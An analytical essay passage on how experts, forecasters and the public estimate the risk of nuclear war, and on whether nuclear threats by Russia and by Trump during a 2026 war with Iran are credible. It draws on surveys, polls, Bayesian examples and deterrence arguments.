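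The superforecasters' answers are slightly inconsistent. The yearly rate is 0.07% for a war that kills a tenth of humanity, some 800 million people, but 0.05% for one that kills more than 10 million. The larger disaster can't be more likely, because any war that kills 800 million people also kills more than 10 million. The answers came from two panels with different members, and the first panel answered within months of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. But the difference between the two rates is too small to mean much.

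*Russia-Ukraine Conflict* put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 at 0.35%, and judged this similar to the yearly risk during the Cold War. By comparison, the Cold War public looks pessimistic too, with the Pittsburgh average at about 1% a year. However, the forecasters had the advantage of knowing that the Cold War had ended without a full-scale nuclear war.

### Strategists in 2005 and 2025

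Lugar, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent his questions to 132 experts whose opinions he respected. The 85 who replied included a former defence secretary, a former CIA director and the disarmament campaigner Joseph Rotblat. Their median estimate of the chance of a nuclear attack was 10% within five years and 20% within ten, or about 2.2% a year. That is almost nine times the specialists' rate in 2024, but the two estimates are mainly for different events. Lugar's survey took place four years after the attacks of September 2001, and 79% of his experts thought terrorists were more likely than a government to carry out a nuclear attack. So many of them must have had a single bomb in mind rather than a war between states.

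Lugar warned that this was not a scientific poll, and his experts disagreed widely. Six put the five-year risk at or near zero, and nine put it at 50% or more. Four thought an attack within ten years was certain.

Strategists were much less alarmed in the latest large survey of them. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports answers that the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, collected in November and December 2025 from 447 respondents from 72 countries. About half were US citizens, and roughly three-quarters were over 50. Only 22% expected a state or terrorist group to use nuclear weapons in the next ten years.

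Since this is a share of respondents, the right comparison is with an ordinary poll. Around the same time, 46% of Americans told YouGov that their country was likely to get into a nuclear war within ten years. The strategists' question covered any use of nuclear weapons by anyone, so their figure should have been higher. The answer options differed, but a gap this large is hard to explain by wording alone.

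Strategists' opinions also change fast. A year earlier, 48% of the Atlantic Council's respondents had expected nuclear use within a decade. Between the two surveys, the share expecting it from Russia fell from 26% to 15%, and from North Korea from 24% to 10%, while the share expecting it from the United States rose from 5% to 8%. Amy Woolf, a nuclear weapons specialist, suggested that people had become less worried about Russia using the weapons in Ukraine. The earlier survey also had a different group of respondents, just over 350 people. Still, expert opinion about the next decade is not a very steady guide if it can halve in a year.

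### Why experts disagree with each other

Forecasters usually start from a base rate, how often something has happened before. In the 2022 tournament, the most common base rate for a nuclear catastrophe was zero, because the bombs of 1945 killed too few people to meet the definition. Some forecasters instead counted hostile uses of nuclear weapons and got one or two in 77 years. Others excluded the Second World War as a special case, which again gave a base rate of zero.

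Some of those who started from zero used the "rule of three". If something has not happened in n years, one can be about 95% confident that its yearly chance is below 3/n, which is 3.9% for 77 years without a nuclear war. This rules out very little. If the true risk were 1% a year, the world would have had a 46% chance of getting through those years safely, and if it were 0.1%, a 93% chance. So eight decades without a nuclear war are good news, but they are consistent with both optimistic and moderately pessimistic estimates.

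Forecasters who gave more weight to the Cold War's near misses tended to reach higher estimates. They had to decide which incidents counted and how close each had come to war, and governments may still be keeping some incidents secret. When estimating the gravest outcomes, forecasters also disagreed about nuclear winter, the theory that soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Some thought a war between India and Pakistan could cause one, while others doubted that even a global war would.

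Small disagreements can also multiply. For the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), 36 specialists and forecasters attended workshops on imaginary crises in 2029 between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China. Each crisis began with 25 deaths. The participants estimated the chance of five further steps:

- another 100 deaths
- an alert of the adversary's nuclear forces
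- the adversary's use of a nuclear weapon in the region
- American nuclear use
- a nuclear attack on a US state

If a crisis goes through all five steps in order, the chance of reaching the last one is the product of the five probabilities. A participant who gives each step a 10% chance gets a result of one in 100,000, while one who gives each step 1% gets one in ten billion. A tenfold disagreement about each step thus becomes a 100,000-fold disagreement about the result. In one of the China scenarios, the highest and lowest estimates differed by twenty orders of magnitude.

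The participants also disagreed about how a crisis would escalate. On average, each gave a single sequence of steps a 70% to 75% chance, assuming the crisis ended in an attack on a US state. But in every scenario the group had at least five different favourite sequences, and some people skipped most of the steps. Although the participants talked about how uncertain escalation was, their estimates implied that they were confident about how it would go.

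People who fear nuclear war may be more likely to make a career of studying it, which might push specialists' estimates up. Earlier forecasting research found that specialists tend to be more pessimistic than skilled forecasters about the events they study. In the 2024 study, specialists on the Korean Peninsula gave a conflict there a 28% chance of being the main cause of any nuclear catastrophe, compared with 20% among the other specialists. The study found no significant difference of this kind for three other conflicts. The Carnegie Endowment researchers found no link between people's field and their estimates. In the 2022 tournament, experts on other subjects gave the same median probability as the nuclear specialists (8%) for the death of a tenth of humanity by 2100. Many of these experts worked on other possible catastrophes and may also be prone to worry, but there is little evidence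 that studying nuclear weapons in particular makes people more pessimistic.

Experts also almost never find out whether their estimates were right. A weather forecaster can compare her chances of rain with what happened each day, and after a few hundred days she knows how good her percentages are. Superforecasters' record is a reason to take their lower estimates seriously, but most of the evidence for their accuracy comes from questions that resolve within one to six months. Nobody has shown that this skill carries over to predicting wars twenty years ahead.

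The estimates of Lugar's experts take a long time to test. No nuclear attack had occurred by 2015, so the four who were certain of one were wrong. The median estimate of 20% per decade is still easily consistent with the record, because it implies a 64% chance of two decades without an attack. A five-year estimate of 10% likewise implies a 90% chance of no attack, so it could hold up without the "gruesome" 2010 that a blogger at Arms Control Wonk (2009) suggested the five-year estimates would need. Garwin's estimate of 20% a year is easier to judge, because it implied only an 11% chance of a decade without an attack.

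To avoid waiting for the outcomes, Williams and colleagues asked participants to predict the median expert's answers as well as the events. Research on other questions suggests that this method can produce forecasts as accurate as those scored against the truth. But if most experts make the same mistake, the method rewards participants who make it too. In *Framing the Questions*, Scouras doubts that anyone will determine the actual risk precisely, but argues that studying it may still produce insights useful for policy.

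### Is the public complacent?

The public considers nuclear war at least as likely as experts do, so a lower estimate of its probability does not explain why people rarely act. The direct comparisons are limited because the people who answered the same questions as the experts were college graduates or followers of world news, not a cross-section of the population. Broader polls, however, also suggest that the public's estimates are no lower than the experts'.

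Experts seem to give a small risk more weight than the public does. Of the experts who answered Lugar's question about spending, 79% said their country spent too little on stopping the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and none said it spent too much. Antony Blinken, the former US secretary of state, has said that a rise in the chance of Russian nuclear use "from 5 to 15 per cent" was serious enough to affect which weapons the United States sent to Ukraine. Many citizens would estimate a higher risk than that but not change their behavior.

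The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because analysts are paid and expected to work on nuclear risk, while citizens who go to a meeting give up their free time. None of these forecasting studies asked both groups how much they worry about the risk or what they do about it. The difference in how much weight the two groups give the risk is inferred from their behaviour, some of which is part of the specialists' job.

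In other studies, researchers have asked elites and the public identical questions, but about policy. For *German views on US nuclear weapons in Europe* (Onderco and Smetana, 2021), YouGov surveyed 101 of the 709 members of the German parliament and 2,020 citizens in 2020 about the American nuclear bombs stored in Germany. Among the members, 57% agreed that the bombs deter nuclear attacks on NATO countries, compared with 34% of citizens. About a quarter of the citizens didn't know. The gap may have narrowed since then, because the share of Germans who thought the weapons helped to deter attacks rose from just under 40% in 2020 to around 60% in 2022, according to War on the Rocks.

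*Elite-public gaps in attitudes to nuclear weapons* (Smetana and Onderco, 2022) compares the views of German parliamentarians and citizens on using nuclear weapons, withdrawing them from Germany and abolishing them worldwide. Most people in both groups opposed nuclear use in all four scenarios, but the parliamentarians opposed it more strongly (Onderco and Smetana, *What Europeans Think About US Nuclear Weapons*). The parliamentarians were also less willing to withdraw the American bombs unconditionally. Neither group thought global disarmament was possible within 50 years, and the citizens were more sceptical.

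None of these answers is an estimate of risk. A member of parliament who thinks the bombs deter Russia may conclude that war is unlikely, or may want the bombs because he thinks Russia is dangerous.

Elites and the public also differ over using nuclear weapons. Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf, in *Elite-public gaps in support for nuclear and chemical strikes*, found a substantial gap between British parliamentarians and citizens. In the United States, Logan found military officers and strategists significantly more reluctant than the public to support a nuclear strike. Members of the public who knew more about nuclear weapons, or cared more about the subject, answered more like the officers. So Americans can think nuclear war fairly likely and still be more willing than officers and strategists to support a nuclear strike, which suggests that a high estimate of the risk does not by itself make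 people cautious.

Elites may also misjudge the public. In *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy*, Kertzer, Busby and colleagues (2025) compared seven pairs of American surveys from 2004 to 2024 and found that foreign policy elites think the public is more isolationist than it is. The study was not specifically about nuclear risk, but an official who believes that voters don't care about the outside world could easily mistake their silence about nuclear weapons for a belief that nothing will happen.

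## Do people think the threats are bluff, and are they right?

A person can expect a nuclear war in her lifetime and still dismiss the latest nuclear threat. Polls suggest that most people don't assume leaders are bluffing, although many specialists regard most of the recent threats as empty. Disbelief alone therefore probably isn't enough to explain the public's calm.

### How a threat becomes believable

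A nuclear threat needs both capability and resolve behind it. Hardly anyone doubts that Russia and the United States have the capability, so arguments about whether they are bluffing are nearly always about resolve. Nobody can observe resolve directly, so adversaries have to infer it from what a leader says and does.

A frightening speech is weak evidence that a leader would use nuclear weapons, because a leader who wouldn't use them can easily give the same speech. Economists call such statements cheap talk. A costly signal is a move expensive or risky enough that a bluffer would hesitate to make it. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a leader is sincere. If sincere leaders and bluffers are equally likely to give a certain speech, hearing it should not change her estimate. But if sincere leaders take warheads out of storage in half of all crises and bluffers do so in one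 crisis out of twenty, seeing warheads moved should raise her estimate to about 71%.

Perkovich therefore considers a threat credible only if it comes from a leader who can order a launch and combines an explicit demand with physical preparations. The situation must also be so dire that the leader has begun preparing his own people for the risk. After nearly every Russian threat that the media reported during the Ukraine war, American, British, French or NATO officials said they had seen no preparations to use nuclear weapons. However, a government that intended to strike would probably try to hide its preparations from the enemy, who might otherwise attack first, and the public might never learn of them.

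Even the intended audience may miss a nuclear threat or hear it late. In 1969 Richard Nixon put American nuclear forces on alert to make Moscow press North Vietnam for concessions, and neither government seems to have reacted. During a crisis between India and Pakistan in 1986–87, a leader of Pakistan's nuclear programme told an Indian journalist that Pakistan would use the bomb if the country's existence were at stake. The warning arrived late because the journalist spent several weeks looking for a publication that would pay more for the interview.

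A leader can also make a threat more believable by giving up the option to back down, which strategists call tying one's hands. National Affairs' *Credible Threats* describes experiments in which British members of parliament and two samples of British citizens considered a crisis over a Russian invasion of Estonia. Putting an automated system in control of the launch could make nuclear threats seem more credible and make people more willing to back down. Automation also makes an unwanted war more likely, because no human can stop a mistaken launch.

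Deliberately starting a nuclear war would be close to suicide, so a threat to do so is hard to believe. Schelling described a less drastic method, "the threat that leaves something to chance". A government can do something that raises the risk of a war nobody chooses, such as putting its forces on alert, and leave its opponent to decide whether to let the risk continue. Schelling compared the brink of war to a curved slope on which a person can slip without deciding to jump.

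An example with invented numbers shows why this can work. Suppose a government counts losing a province as a loss of 10 units and a nuclear war as a loss of 1,000. It would never choose a nuclear war to keep the province. But if running some risk of war were certain to save the province, any risk below 1% (10 divided by 1,000) would be worth taking. An opponent can believe a threat to run a risk that small. Such threats are still dangerous, because ten crises with a 1% risk each carry a combined risk of nearly 10%. A nuclear war could therefore happen even if people are right that neither leader wants one.

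Perkovich thinks leaders exploit people's fear of getting anywhere near a nuclear war. Most people, including most officials, feel this fear without multiplying the probability of war by its consequences, so even a vague reference to nuclear weapons can have an effect.

### What ten quiet episodes show

Someone who has heard many nuclear threats and seen none carried out has good reason to take the next one less seriously. Suppose she initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a leader is sincere. She also assumes that a sincere leader would use a nuclear weapon in 10% of the episodes in which he threatens to, and that a bluffer never would.

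The probability that a sincere leader would get through ten episodes without using a nuclear weapon is 0.9^10, or about 35%. A bluffer would certainly do so. The probability that the leader is sincere and uses none is therefore 0.2 × 0.35, or about 0.07, and the probability that he is bluffing and uses none is 0.8. Her belief that he is sincere should fall from 20% to 0.07 ÷ 0.87, or about 8%.

| Quiet episodes | Belief that the leader is sincere | Chance of nuclear use in the next episode |
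|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 2% |
| 1 | 18% | 1.8% |
| 10 | 8% | 0.8% |
| 20 | 3% | 0.3% |

After ten quiet episodes, the danger in the next one is less than half what it was, but still almost one in a hundred. The result also depends on how often a sincere leader would act. If he would use a weapon in only 2% of episodes, ten quiet ones reduce the belief that he is sincere from 20% to just 17%.

The hardest part in practice is deciding which threats count as tests of a leader's sincerity. A threat is usually conditional, and if the condition is never met, a sincere leader has no more reason to act than a bluffer. If a man says he will shoot anyone who enters his house and nobody tries to enter, we can't tell whether he was bluffing. Treating all 135 Russian threats counted by Voice of America as tests would reduce a 20% belief that the leader is sincere to about one in six million. Perkovich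 counts only one serious threat in the same period, and a single test would leave the belief at 18%.

Some Russian threats did have conditions that other countries later met. In September 2022, Russia's ambassador in Washington warned that supplying Ukraine with ATACMS, a long-range missile, could draw the United States into a military conflict with Russia. The United States later supplied the missiles, and no such conflict followed. Such outcomes are evidence that Russia was bluffing, at least about weapons deliveries. They are much weaker evidence of what Russia would do if NATO troops entered the war or if Russia were about to lose Crimea.

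A threat can also go untested because it worked. If NATO kept its troops out of Ukraine partly for fear of nuclear war, the lack of a nuclear strike doesn't show that the fear was groundless. Americans seem to have discounted the threats somewhat but not completely. In AP-NORC's polls, strong concern about a nuclear attack on Ukraine fell roughly as it would if people had followed this arithmetic over four years of war.

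### What the public believed

Quinnipiac University surveyed 1,374 American adults by telephone on 4–6 March 2022, in the second week of the invasion (*Vast Majority of Americans Say Ban Russian Oil*, 2022). 60% said Putin would be willing to use nuclear weapons against NATO members, and 28% said he wouldn't. Republicans (65%) and Democrats (67%) largely agreed that he would, but women (72%) were much more likely than men (48%) to think so.

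Many respondents also thought Putin was mentally unstable, and their share rose from 49% to 60% in a single week. This belief may help explain the first result, because a threat that would be suicidal to carry out is easier to believe from someone who may not care about the consequences.

In late October 2022, the polling firm Redfield & Wilton Strategies asked 1,500 eligible American voters whether it was "a realistic possibility" that Putin might use a nuclear bomb in Ukraine. More than half (58%) called it realistic (44%) or very realistic (14%), while 12% called it unrealistic or very unrealistic.

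Both polls are evidence against the idea that people didn't believe the threats, but neither shows that most Americans expected a nuclear attack. A person might believe Putin would be willing to use nuclear weapons if NATO armies were marching on Moscow, but also that NATO would never do that. Someone could also reasonably call a 5% chance a realistic possibility. The pollsters didn't ask whether any particular statement by Putin was a bluff.

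CBS News (2026) came closer to asking this about an American president. On 7 April 2026, during the war with Iran, Donald Trump posted that "a whole civilization will die tonight" if Iran did not make a deal. Over the next three days, CBS News and YouGov showed the post to 2,387 American adults. Of these adults, 68% had already seen or read at least something about it, 59% disliked it and 19% liked it. The pollsters then asked what people thought the ideas in Trump's posts about Iran were meant to be.

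| | What Trump intends to do at the time | Negotiating strategies | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 33% | 24% | 43% |
| Democrats | 50% | 14% | 36% |
| Independents | 33% | 22% | 44% |
| Republicans | 18% | 37% | 45% |

Only about a quarter thought the posts were purely a bargaining tactic. Even among Republicans, who were more inclined to see them that way, 63% thought the posts at least partly reflected what Trump meant to do. CBS News' *Few see U.S. goals being met in Iran yet* reports that Republicans who identified with Trump's MAGA movement liked the post more than others did, while the rest of the party disliked it more than they liked it.

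Some respondents who answered "both" may have thought that Trump meant some posts and not others. Others may have thought that he was bargaining but would carry out the threat if Iran refused, which is what a sincere threat normally involves. The question covered all his posts about Iran, did not mention nuclear weapons, and came after reports of a ceasefire. Most respondents didn't choose the bluff interpretation, even though they knew by then that no civilisation had died, which probably made it more attractive than it had been on the morning of the post.

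Belief in a threat can influence what policies people want. When researchers surveyed Germans about military aid to Ukraine, large shares thought Russia's nuclear threats were credible, and those who did were much less willing to send modern weapons. Some Germans may have opposed sending weapons for other reasons and found the threats a convenient argument. Still, people who think a threat is real may respond by wanting their government to do less to provoke an attack, and anyone looking only for protests would miss that response.

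### The dispute over autumn 2022

Specialists disagree most about September and October 2022, when Russian forces were retreating and Putin said he was not bluffing. According to Perkovich, US intelligence secretly told President Joe Biden there was up to a 50% chance of Russian nuclear use if Russia's lines failed dramatically and its control of Crimea was in doubt. The evidence included intercepted Russian military communications. Perkovich had also heard vague hints of activity that might have been preparation of shorter-range nuclear weapons.

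This estimate applied only if the Russian front collapsed, though it is easily misquoted as an even chance of nuclear war. If officials had thought that a collapse was 30% likely, and that Russia wouldn't use nuclear weapons otherwise, the overall chance would have been at most 15%. Antony Blinken's upper figure was also 15%, though he may have been describing a different moment. Russia lost ground that autumn but kept Crimea, so nobody found out what it would have done.

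In *Another Crazy Train*, their podcast of 22 October, Jeffrey Lewis and Aaron Stein (2022) were scornful of the public evidence behind reports that a Russian "nuclear convoy" was heading for Ukraine. The reports relied on footage of a train carrying ordinary military trucks and armoured vehicles with a new type of gun turret, which analysts associated with the unit that guards and moves Russia's nuclear weapons. But the turret was in serial production and could go on many vehicles, and the train was near Moscow, far from the front. Lewis had more respect for another group, which had noticed Russian bombers at an unusual air base, but he thought the public had read far too much into the sighting.

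These criticisms don't really contradict the US officials, who had access to intercepts that Lewis and Stein didn't. The danger that week could have been real even if a newspaper was wrong about a train.

The London think tank Chatham House went further in a paper completed in March 2023. It argued that Russian rhetoric had misled Western commentators, including experienced ones, who treated each new statement as a change in nuclear policy. The paper describes Putin's September speech as neither new nor escalatory, and points out that analysts had anticipated the scenario in it months before. Several other alarming announcements had little behind them:

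- Three days into the invasion, Putin put his nuclear forces on a "special mode of combat duty". Neither Russian nor foreign experts recognised the phrase.
- Russian threats to use the Sarmat missile and the Poseidon underwater drone were implausible, because neither weapon was yet in service.
- The words "This is not a bluff" made Putin less believable, since many Western analysts observed that only habitual bluffers need to say so.

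Chatham House treats the speech as familiar noise, while Perkovich counts it as the war's one serious threat. They differ partly because they weigh different evidence. Chatham House relied mainly on the speech, Russian doctrine and the lack of any visible change in Russia's forces. Perkovich also considered the military situation and what he had learned about the secret intelligence. The military situation matters because a speech that contains nothing new can still become more dangerous when an army is retreating.

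Chatham House argues less convincingly that reports of Russian commanders discussing the use of nuclear weapons are somewhat reassuring. It reasons that because no nuclear attack followed, the commanders had evidently considered the option and rejected it. But even if the chance of an attack had been 15%, there would most likely have been no attack, so the absence of one doesn't show whether the danger was modest or nonexistent.

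Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, is more cautious. In *The limits of nuclear threats* (2026), he writes that it is not certain whether Russia was considering nuclear use that autumn. He suggests comparing threats with the conditions in Russia's doctrine, which at the time allowed nuclear use only in response to a nuclear attack or to conventional aggression that put the existence of the state in jeopardy. Losing the war in Ukraine would hardly meet that condition, because Russia could end the war by withdrawing its troops. Russia tried to strengthen its case by annexing the Ukrainian regions it held, but most of the world didn't recognise the annexation.

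Nuclear doctrine is only a partial guide to whether a threat is a bluff, because the government that wrote it can rewrite it. In November 2024 Russia widened its conditions for using nuclear weapons to include a "critical threat" to its sovereignty or territorial integrity. But the old wording did restrict what Russian officials could plausibly say in 2022. Under pressure from China, India and others, Russia stated that its doctrine "does not admit of expansive interpretation".

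In September 2023, Frederick, Cozad and Stark (2023) still judged deliberate Russian nuclear escalation "highly plausible" in *Escalation in the War in Ukraine*, a report for the research organisation RAND. They thought Russia had probably been held back by NATO's military strength, the likely reaction of China and other countries, and its own belief that it could reach its goals without escalating further. Battlefield defeats could weaken that belief, so Russia's restraint in 2022 does not guarantee restraint later.

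### Threats that work without convincing anyone

A threat can influence a leader who mostly doubts it. Trump has claimed that he threatened China and Russia with nuclear weapons during his first term. He said that the leader he threatened "didn't believe me", but added, "he believed me ten percent. And that's all he needed." The story may be untrue, but the reasoning is sound, because a 10% chance of nuclear war would make almost any government hesitate.

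In *The Effectiveness of Russian Nuclear Signaling in the Ukraine War*, Reif (2026) writes that Russia used its threats to try to keep Western forces out of Ukraine, limit Western aid and force Ukraine to capitulate. Ukraine did not capitulate. The American research organisation CNA (2025) concluded that the threats had deterred direct Western intervention but had not stopped the flow of military aid. Even the deterrent effect is uncertain, because NATO governments had other reasons not to fight Russia, including the great harm its conventional forces could do them.

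The effect on aid is more disputed. Idarand (2025) argues in *For as Long as It Works* that Western governments imposed red lines on themselves and that Ukraine suffered for their caution. Chatham House agrees, citing German chancellor Olaf Scholz, who openly gave the danger of a third world war as a reason to limit support. It says Ukraine's allies repeatedly went further only after finding that a supposed Russian red line was fictitious. Frederick and colleagues, by contrast, thought that Russian escalation had mainly hardened Ukrainian and NATO opposition. Podvig also doubts that nuclear weapons were effective for coercion. These judgements are partly compatible, since a threat can delay a shipment of missiles without stopping it.

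Repetition weakened Russia's nuclear threats, and Russian experts argued about whether Moscow's signals were still credible, according to Fink, Rosa-Hernandez and Overfield (2024) in *Russia's Political-Military Establishment Debates Credibility of Nuclear Threats and Potential Nuclear Employment*. CNA reports that some military elites wanted new measures to restore the threats' force. A string of empty threats is therefore more dangerous than it seems, because a leader who finds that nobody listens any more may either stop making threats or try something more drastic.

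Perkovich describes two possible mistakes. If journalists call every menacing remark a nuclear threat, people get used to them and may not notice a real one, which he compares to the boy who cried wolf. He compares the other mistake to Pearl Harbor: people who assume that an enemy would never dare to attack may miss the signs that he has become desperate. The media have some control over the effect of threats. Chatham House cites a study which found that threats by Russia's deputy foreign minister had no impact when Western media ignored them.

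### Russia and Iran in 2026

In 2026, specialists still discounted Russian threats, but with more reservations. In early October, Day's *Why Putin Is Threatening Nuclear War Over Kaliningrad* (2026) asked Russia experts about threats concerning that Russian territory, which lies between Poland and Lithuania. A few days later, Brookings' *Why Putin is again rattling the nuclear saber* (2026) argued that Putin does not want a nuclear war and raises the threat to bully. According to the summary of Steven Pifer's Brookings analysis in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), he added that Western leaders could not wholly discount the threats. But he saw a pattern of the Kremlin not following through when it talks about nuclear use in implausible circumstances.

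Stulberg (2026), in the *Orbis* essay *Reading Russia's Nuclear Threats*, gives a reason not to extend this pattern too far. After the fears of 2022 proved unfounded, many observers decided the threats were hollow and blamed Western governments for delaying aid. Since then, Russia has suffered more setbacks, and Ukraine has struck deep inside Russian territory, even hitting nuclear-capable bombers. Stulberg thinks this pressure has made the threats more credible and raised the risk of unintended escalation.

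Pifer and Stulberg can both be right, because Pifer's rule applies to threats made in implausible circumstances, and Stulberg worries that the circumstances may be becoming more plausible. The discounting example assumes that a leader is either sincere or bluffing and stays that way, but a leader may bluff while he expects to win a war and become sincere when he starts to lose.

During the war with Iran, observers disagreed about whether Trump had made a nuclear threat at all. His April post did not mention nuclear weapons. Perkovich suggests judging how grave a statement is by asking whether it came from a leader who can order a launch, whether it contained a clear demand, whether that leader's country had suffered losses that meet its stated criteria for nuclear use, and whether the country needed to act at once to relieve a threat. The April post meets the first two tests, but US losses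 were far too small to meet the other two.

Some specialists were still worried about the man making the decision. In *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Slovic and McDermott (2026) warned that Trump had many of the psychological traits that may lead to unwise nuclear use. On 22 September, Trump asked the UN General Assembly whether he should "annihilate the Islamic Republic and do it quickly". The arms control advocate Joe Cirincione argued that only nuclear weapons could kill 92 million people quickly, so the speech had to be a nuclear threat (quoted in Hilden, *State Department insider reveals Trump's plan for 'nuclear genocide'*). This takes Trump very literally. He might have meant destroying the government, and three weeks earlier he had ruled out using nuclear weapons in the war. However, a denial,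 like a threat, doesn't bind him, and he could have changed his mind.

Rumours added to the confusion. On 1 November, the broadcaster Tucker Carlson posted, without giving concrete evidence, that the administration "may be within days of launching a nuclear strike on Iran". Marjorie Taylor Greene, a former Republican congresswoman, had posted a similar claim in August. Shortly after the midterm elections, Trump announced that the war was effectively over.

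In *Why Trump's 'no-lose' nuclear messaging is dangerous*, also in the *Bulletin*, Michelle Dover (2026) thinks these posts may have been part of a two-step method. First, someone with ties to the White House claims that the president is considering nuclear weapons. Then an official or Trump himself dismisses the claim. The administration gets the benefit of a threat without having made one, and Iran can't tell who is telling the truth. Dover considers this dangerous because nobody can control how the other side will respond.

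The evidence for a deliberate method is weak. Greene and Carlson had both criticised the administration, and they may have been repeating gossip or trying to prevent a war. An administration would deny a rumour whether it was false or planted, so the denials don't show which this was. Dover's concern about miscalculation is stronger because it applies even if nobody planned the posts. An Iranian commander who believed Carlson could have reacted the same way whether the White House had supplied the claim or Carlson had invented it.

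For an ordinary American, the sensible response to Carlson's claim was probably to wait for evidence. Someone who panicked in August and again in November would have been wrong both times. But two unsupported rumours are a poor test of whether Trump would ever use nuclear weapons, so they are little help in judging the next warning.

### How the public affects whether others believe a threat

Public opinion may also influence whether a foreign government believes a threat, because a leader who launches nuclear weapons may have to answer to voters. Strategists traditionally judge resolve by material commitments, such as alliance treaties and troops stationed where an attack would kill them. In *Coercive Nuclear Threats Under Domestic Dissonance*, Sukin and Seitz (2026) study how public opinion affects the credibility of threats and leaders' ability to use them.

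Sukin and Seitz tested this with an experimental survey and found that public opinion meaningfully affected how people interpreted nuclear signals, particularly those from democracies. People also gave considerable weight to the psychology and ideology of the leader making the threat. American respondents' opinions about Putin's mental state in March 2022 fit this result. In Britain, Jeremy Corbyn said as leader of the opposition that he would never authorise the use of nuclear weapons as prime minister. If he had won an election, the same submarines and missiles would have posed much less of a threat.

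Officials respond to public opinion too. For *Atomic Responsiveness* (2025), Smetana, Sukin and colleagues ran a survey experiment on British parliamentarians and on British and US government employees. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025), participants were significantly more willing to endorse a first nuclear strike on a non-nuclear adversary if the public supported it. They also found another country's nuclear threat more credible if that country's public supported it. The effect was weaker for retaliation after a nuclear attack, when officials may care less about what voters think.

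Experiments like these suggest that people who never protest may still influence a nuclear crisis through what they tell pollsters. But the experiments measure reactions to imaginary crises, and an official in a real one would also have intelligence reports and frightened colleagues. An Iranian official who saw that 59% of Americans disliked Trump's April post had some reason to doubt that he would carry out the threat, though not a strong one, because an American president can order a nuclear launch without asking anyone.

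## Does trust in deterrence make people feel safe?

People can take a nuclear threat seriously and still feel safe if they trust that fear of retaliation will stop any leader from carrying it out. In the 1980s, Hamilton, Chavez and Keilin sorted people by their outlook on nuclear war and called those with this view "deterrentists". There are good arguments for the view, and most Americans accept at least part of it, but nobody seems to have shown that this is why they worry so little.

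### The case for feeling safe

*Just Like Yesterday* (2023) says that at the start of the nuclear age, many people feared nuclear war would come quickly unless governments banned the weapons or put them under international control. But no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous*, points out that eight more states have built the bomb since then, and nuclear-armed states have gone through many crises and even some wars. In his view, the last real threat of thermonuclear war was arguably the Cuban Missile Crisis.

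d'Ambruoso (2021), in *Long Live the (Nuclear) Revolution*, finds this record convincing because it covers so many kinds of government and several eras. If only Washington and Moscow had avoided nuclear war, the reason might have been something peculiar to those two. He adds that nuclear crises have sobered everyone involved, and that the fear of losing control has helped to contain them. Governments have also responded by setting up hotlines and improving relations.

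This argument requires only that leaders see that a nuclear exchange would ruin their own countries, not that they be kind or wise. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) quotes the political scientist John Mearsheimer, who calls nuclear weapons "the ultimate deterrent" because of the horror associated with their use. People who know nothing about missiles can still trust deterrence, because they can see that leaders of every temperament have controlled these weapons for decades without using them.

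### What people say about nuclear weapons and safety

The Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a think tank, and the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, surveyed 1,133 American adults in February 2023. Of these, 63% said that US nuclear weapons had been effective at preventing conflict with other countries. When asked for the main reason the United States had avoided a nuclear attack, 46% chose its ability to retaliate, the most common answer. Among people who said they were familiar with deterrence, 88% thought it had worked, compared with 56% of the others, who had just read an explanation of it.

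People were less sure what the weapons did for them personally, and 58% said they didn't know enough to judge. Their answers also depend on whose safety the question is about. The first row of the table is from the Chicago Council's survey, and the other two are from YouGov's autumn 2025 poll.

| Question | Safer | Less safe or more dangerous | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do US nuclear weapons do for the country's safety? | 47% | 9% | 24% |
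| How does US possession of nuclear weapons make you feel? | 33% | 26% | 33% |
| What are nuclear weapons doing to the world? | 9% | 69% | 13% |

A person can believe both that nuclear weapons prevent wars and that they make the world more dangerous, because she may be thinking of different weapons. In YouGov's poll, 84% were concerned about North Korea having nuclear weapons and 80% about Russia, but only 49% about the United States. Someone who wishes nobody had the bomb can still want her own country to keep it for as long as Russia does. Among respondents, 56% wanted nuclear states to give up their weapons only if all of them did, while 12% wanted them to do so regardless.

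Deterrence might also make wars rarer but much worse. Rendall (2022) writes in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise* that there have been about two great-power wars per century in modern times. If each would kill 30 million people without nuclear weapons, and nuclear weapons reduced the frequency to one war every 200 years but raised the death toll to a billion, average deaths would rise from 600,000 to five million a year. Anyone who accepted these mostly invented figures could truthfully tell pollsters both that nuclear weapons prevent conflict and that they make the world more dangerous.

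People may also judge the near and distant future differently. Rendall cites a study of British attitudes in the 1980s that found many people thought nuclear war probable in the long run but saw deterrence as the best available way to keep the peace for as long as possible.

The American polls don't show how many people hold both views. The 33% in YouGov's poll who felt safer and the 69% who thought the world more dangerous could be almost entirely different people. But among Republicans the figures were 54% and 57%, so at least 11% of them gave both answers. Stronger evidence comes from a survey of 27,250 people in 24 countries. In *Rethinking the Deterrence-Disarmament Dichotomy*, Sukin, Rodriguez and Herzog found that people commonly support both deterrence and disarmament, perhaps because they see both as ways of reducing nuclear danger.

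### What 80 quiet years can show

A yearly risk of 1% would still produce 80 quiet years about 45% of the time, so the record can't rule it out. The record is better evidence against higher estimates, because a yearly risk of 3% would produce 80 quiet years only 9% of the time, and a risk of 5% less than 2% of the time.

Suppose a woman at first thinks yearly risks of 0.1% and 1% are equally plausible. Eighty quiet years are about twice as likely under the lower risk, so after living through them she should favour it by about two to one. Her average estimate falls from 0.55% to about 0.4%, which is somewhat reassuring but hardly enough to calm a worried person.

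The record barely helps distinguish a risk of one in a thousand from one in a million, because either would very probably have produced 80 years without nuclear war. People who treat the danger as practically zero must therefore be relying on something else, such as a belief that no leader would ever choose ruin. Rendall thinks the true risk is closer to one in a hundred than one in a million. Estimating the risk from the record also assumes that it has stayed constant, although the early decades, when few states had the bomb, may be a poor guide to a world with nine nuclear powers.

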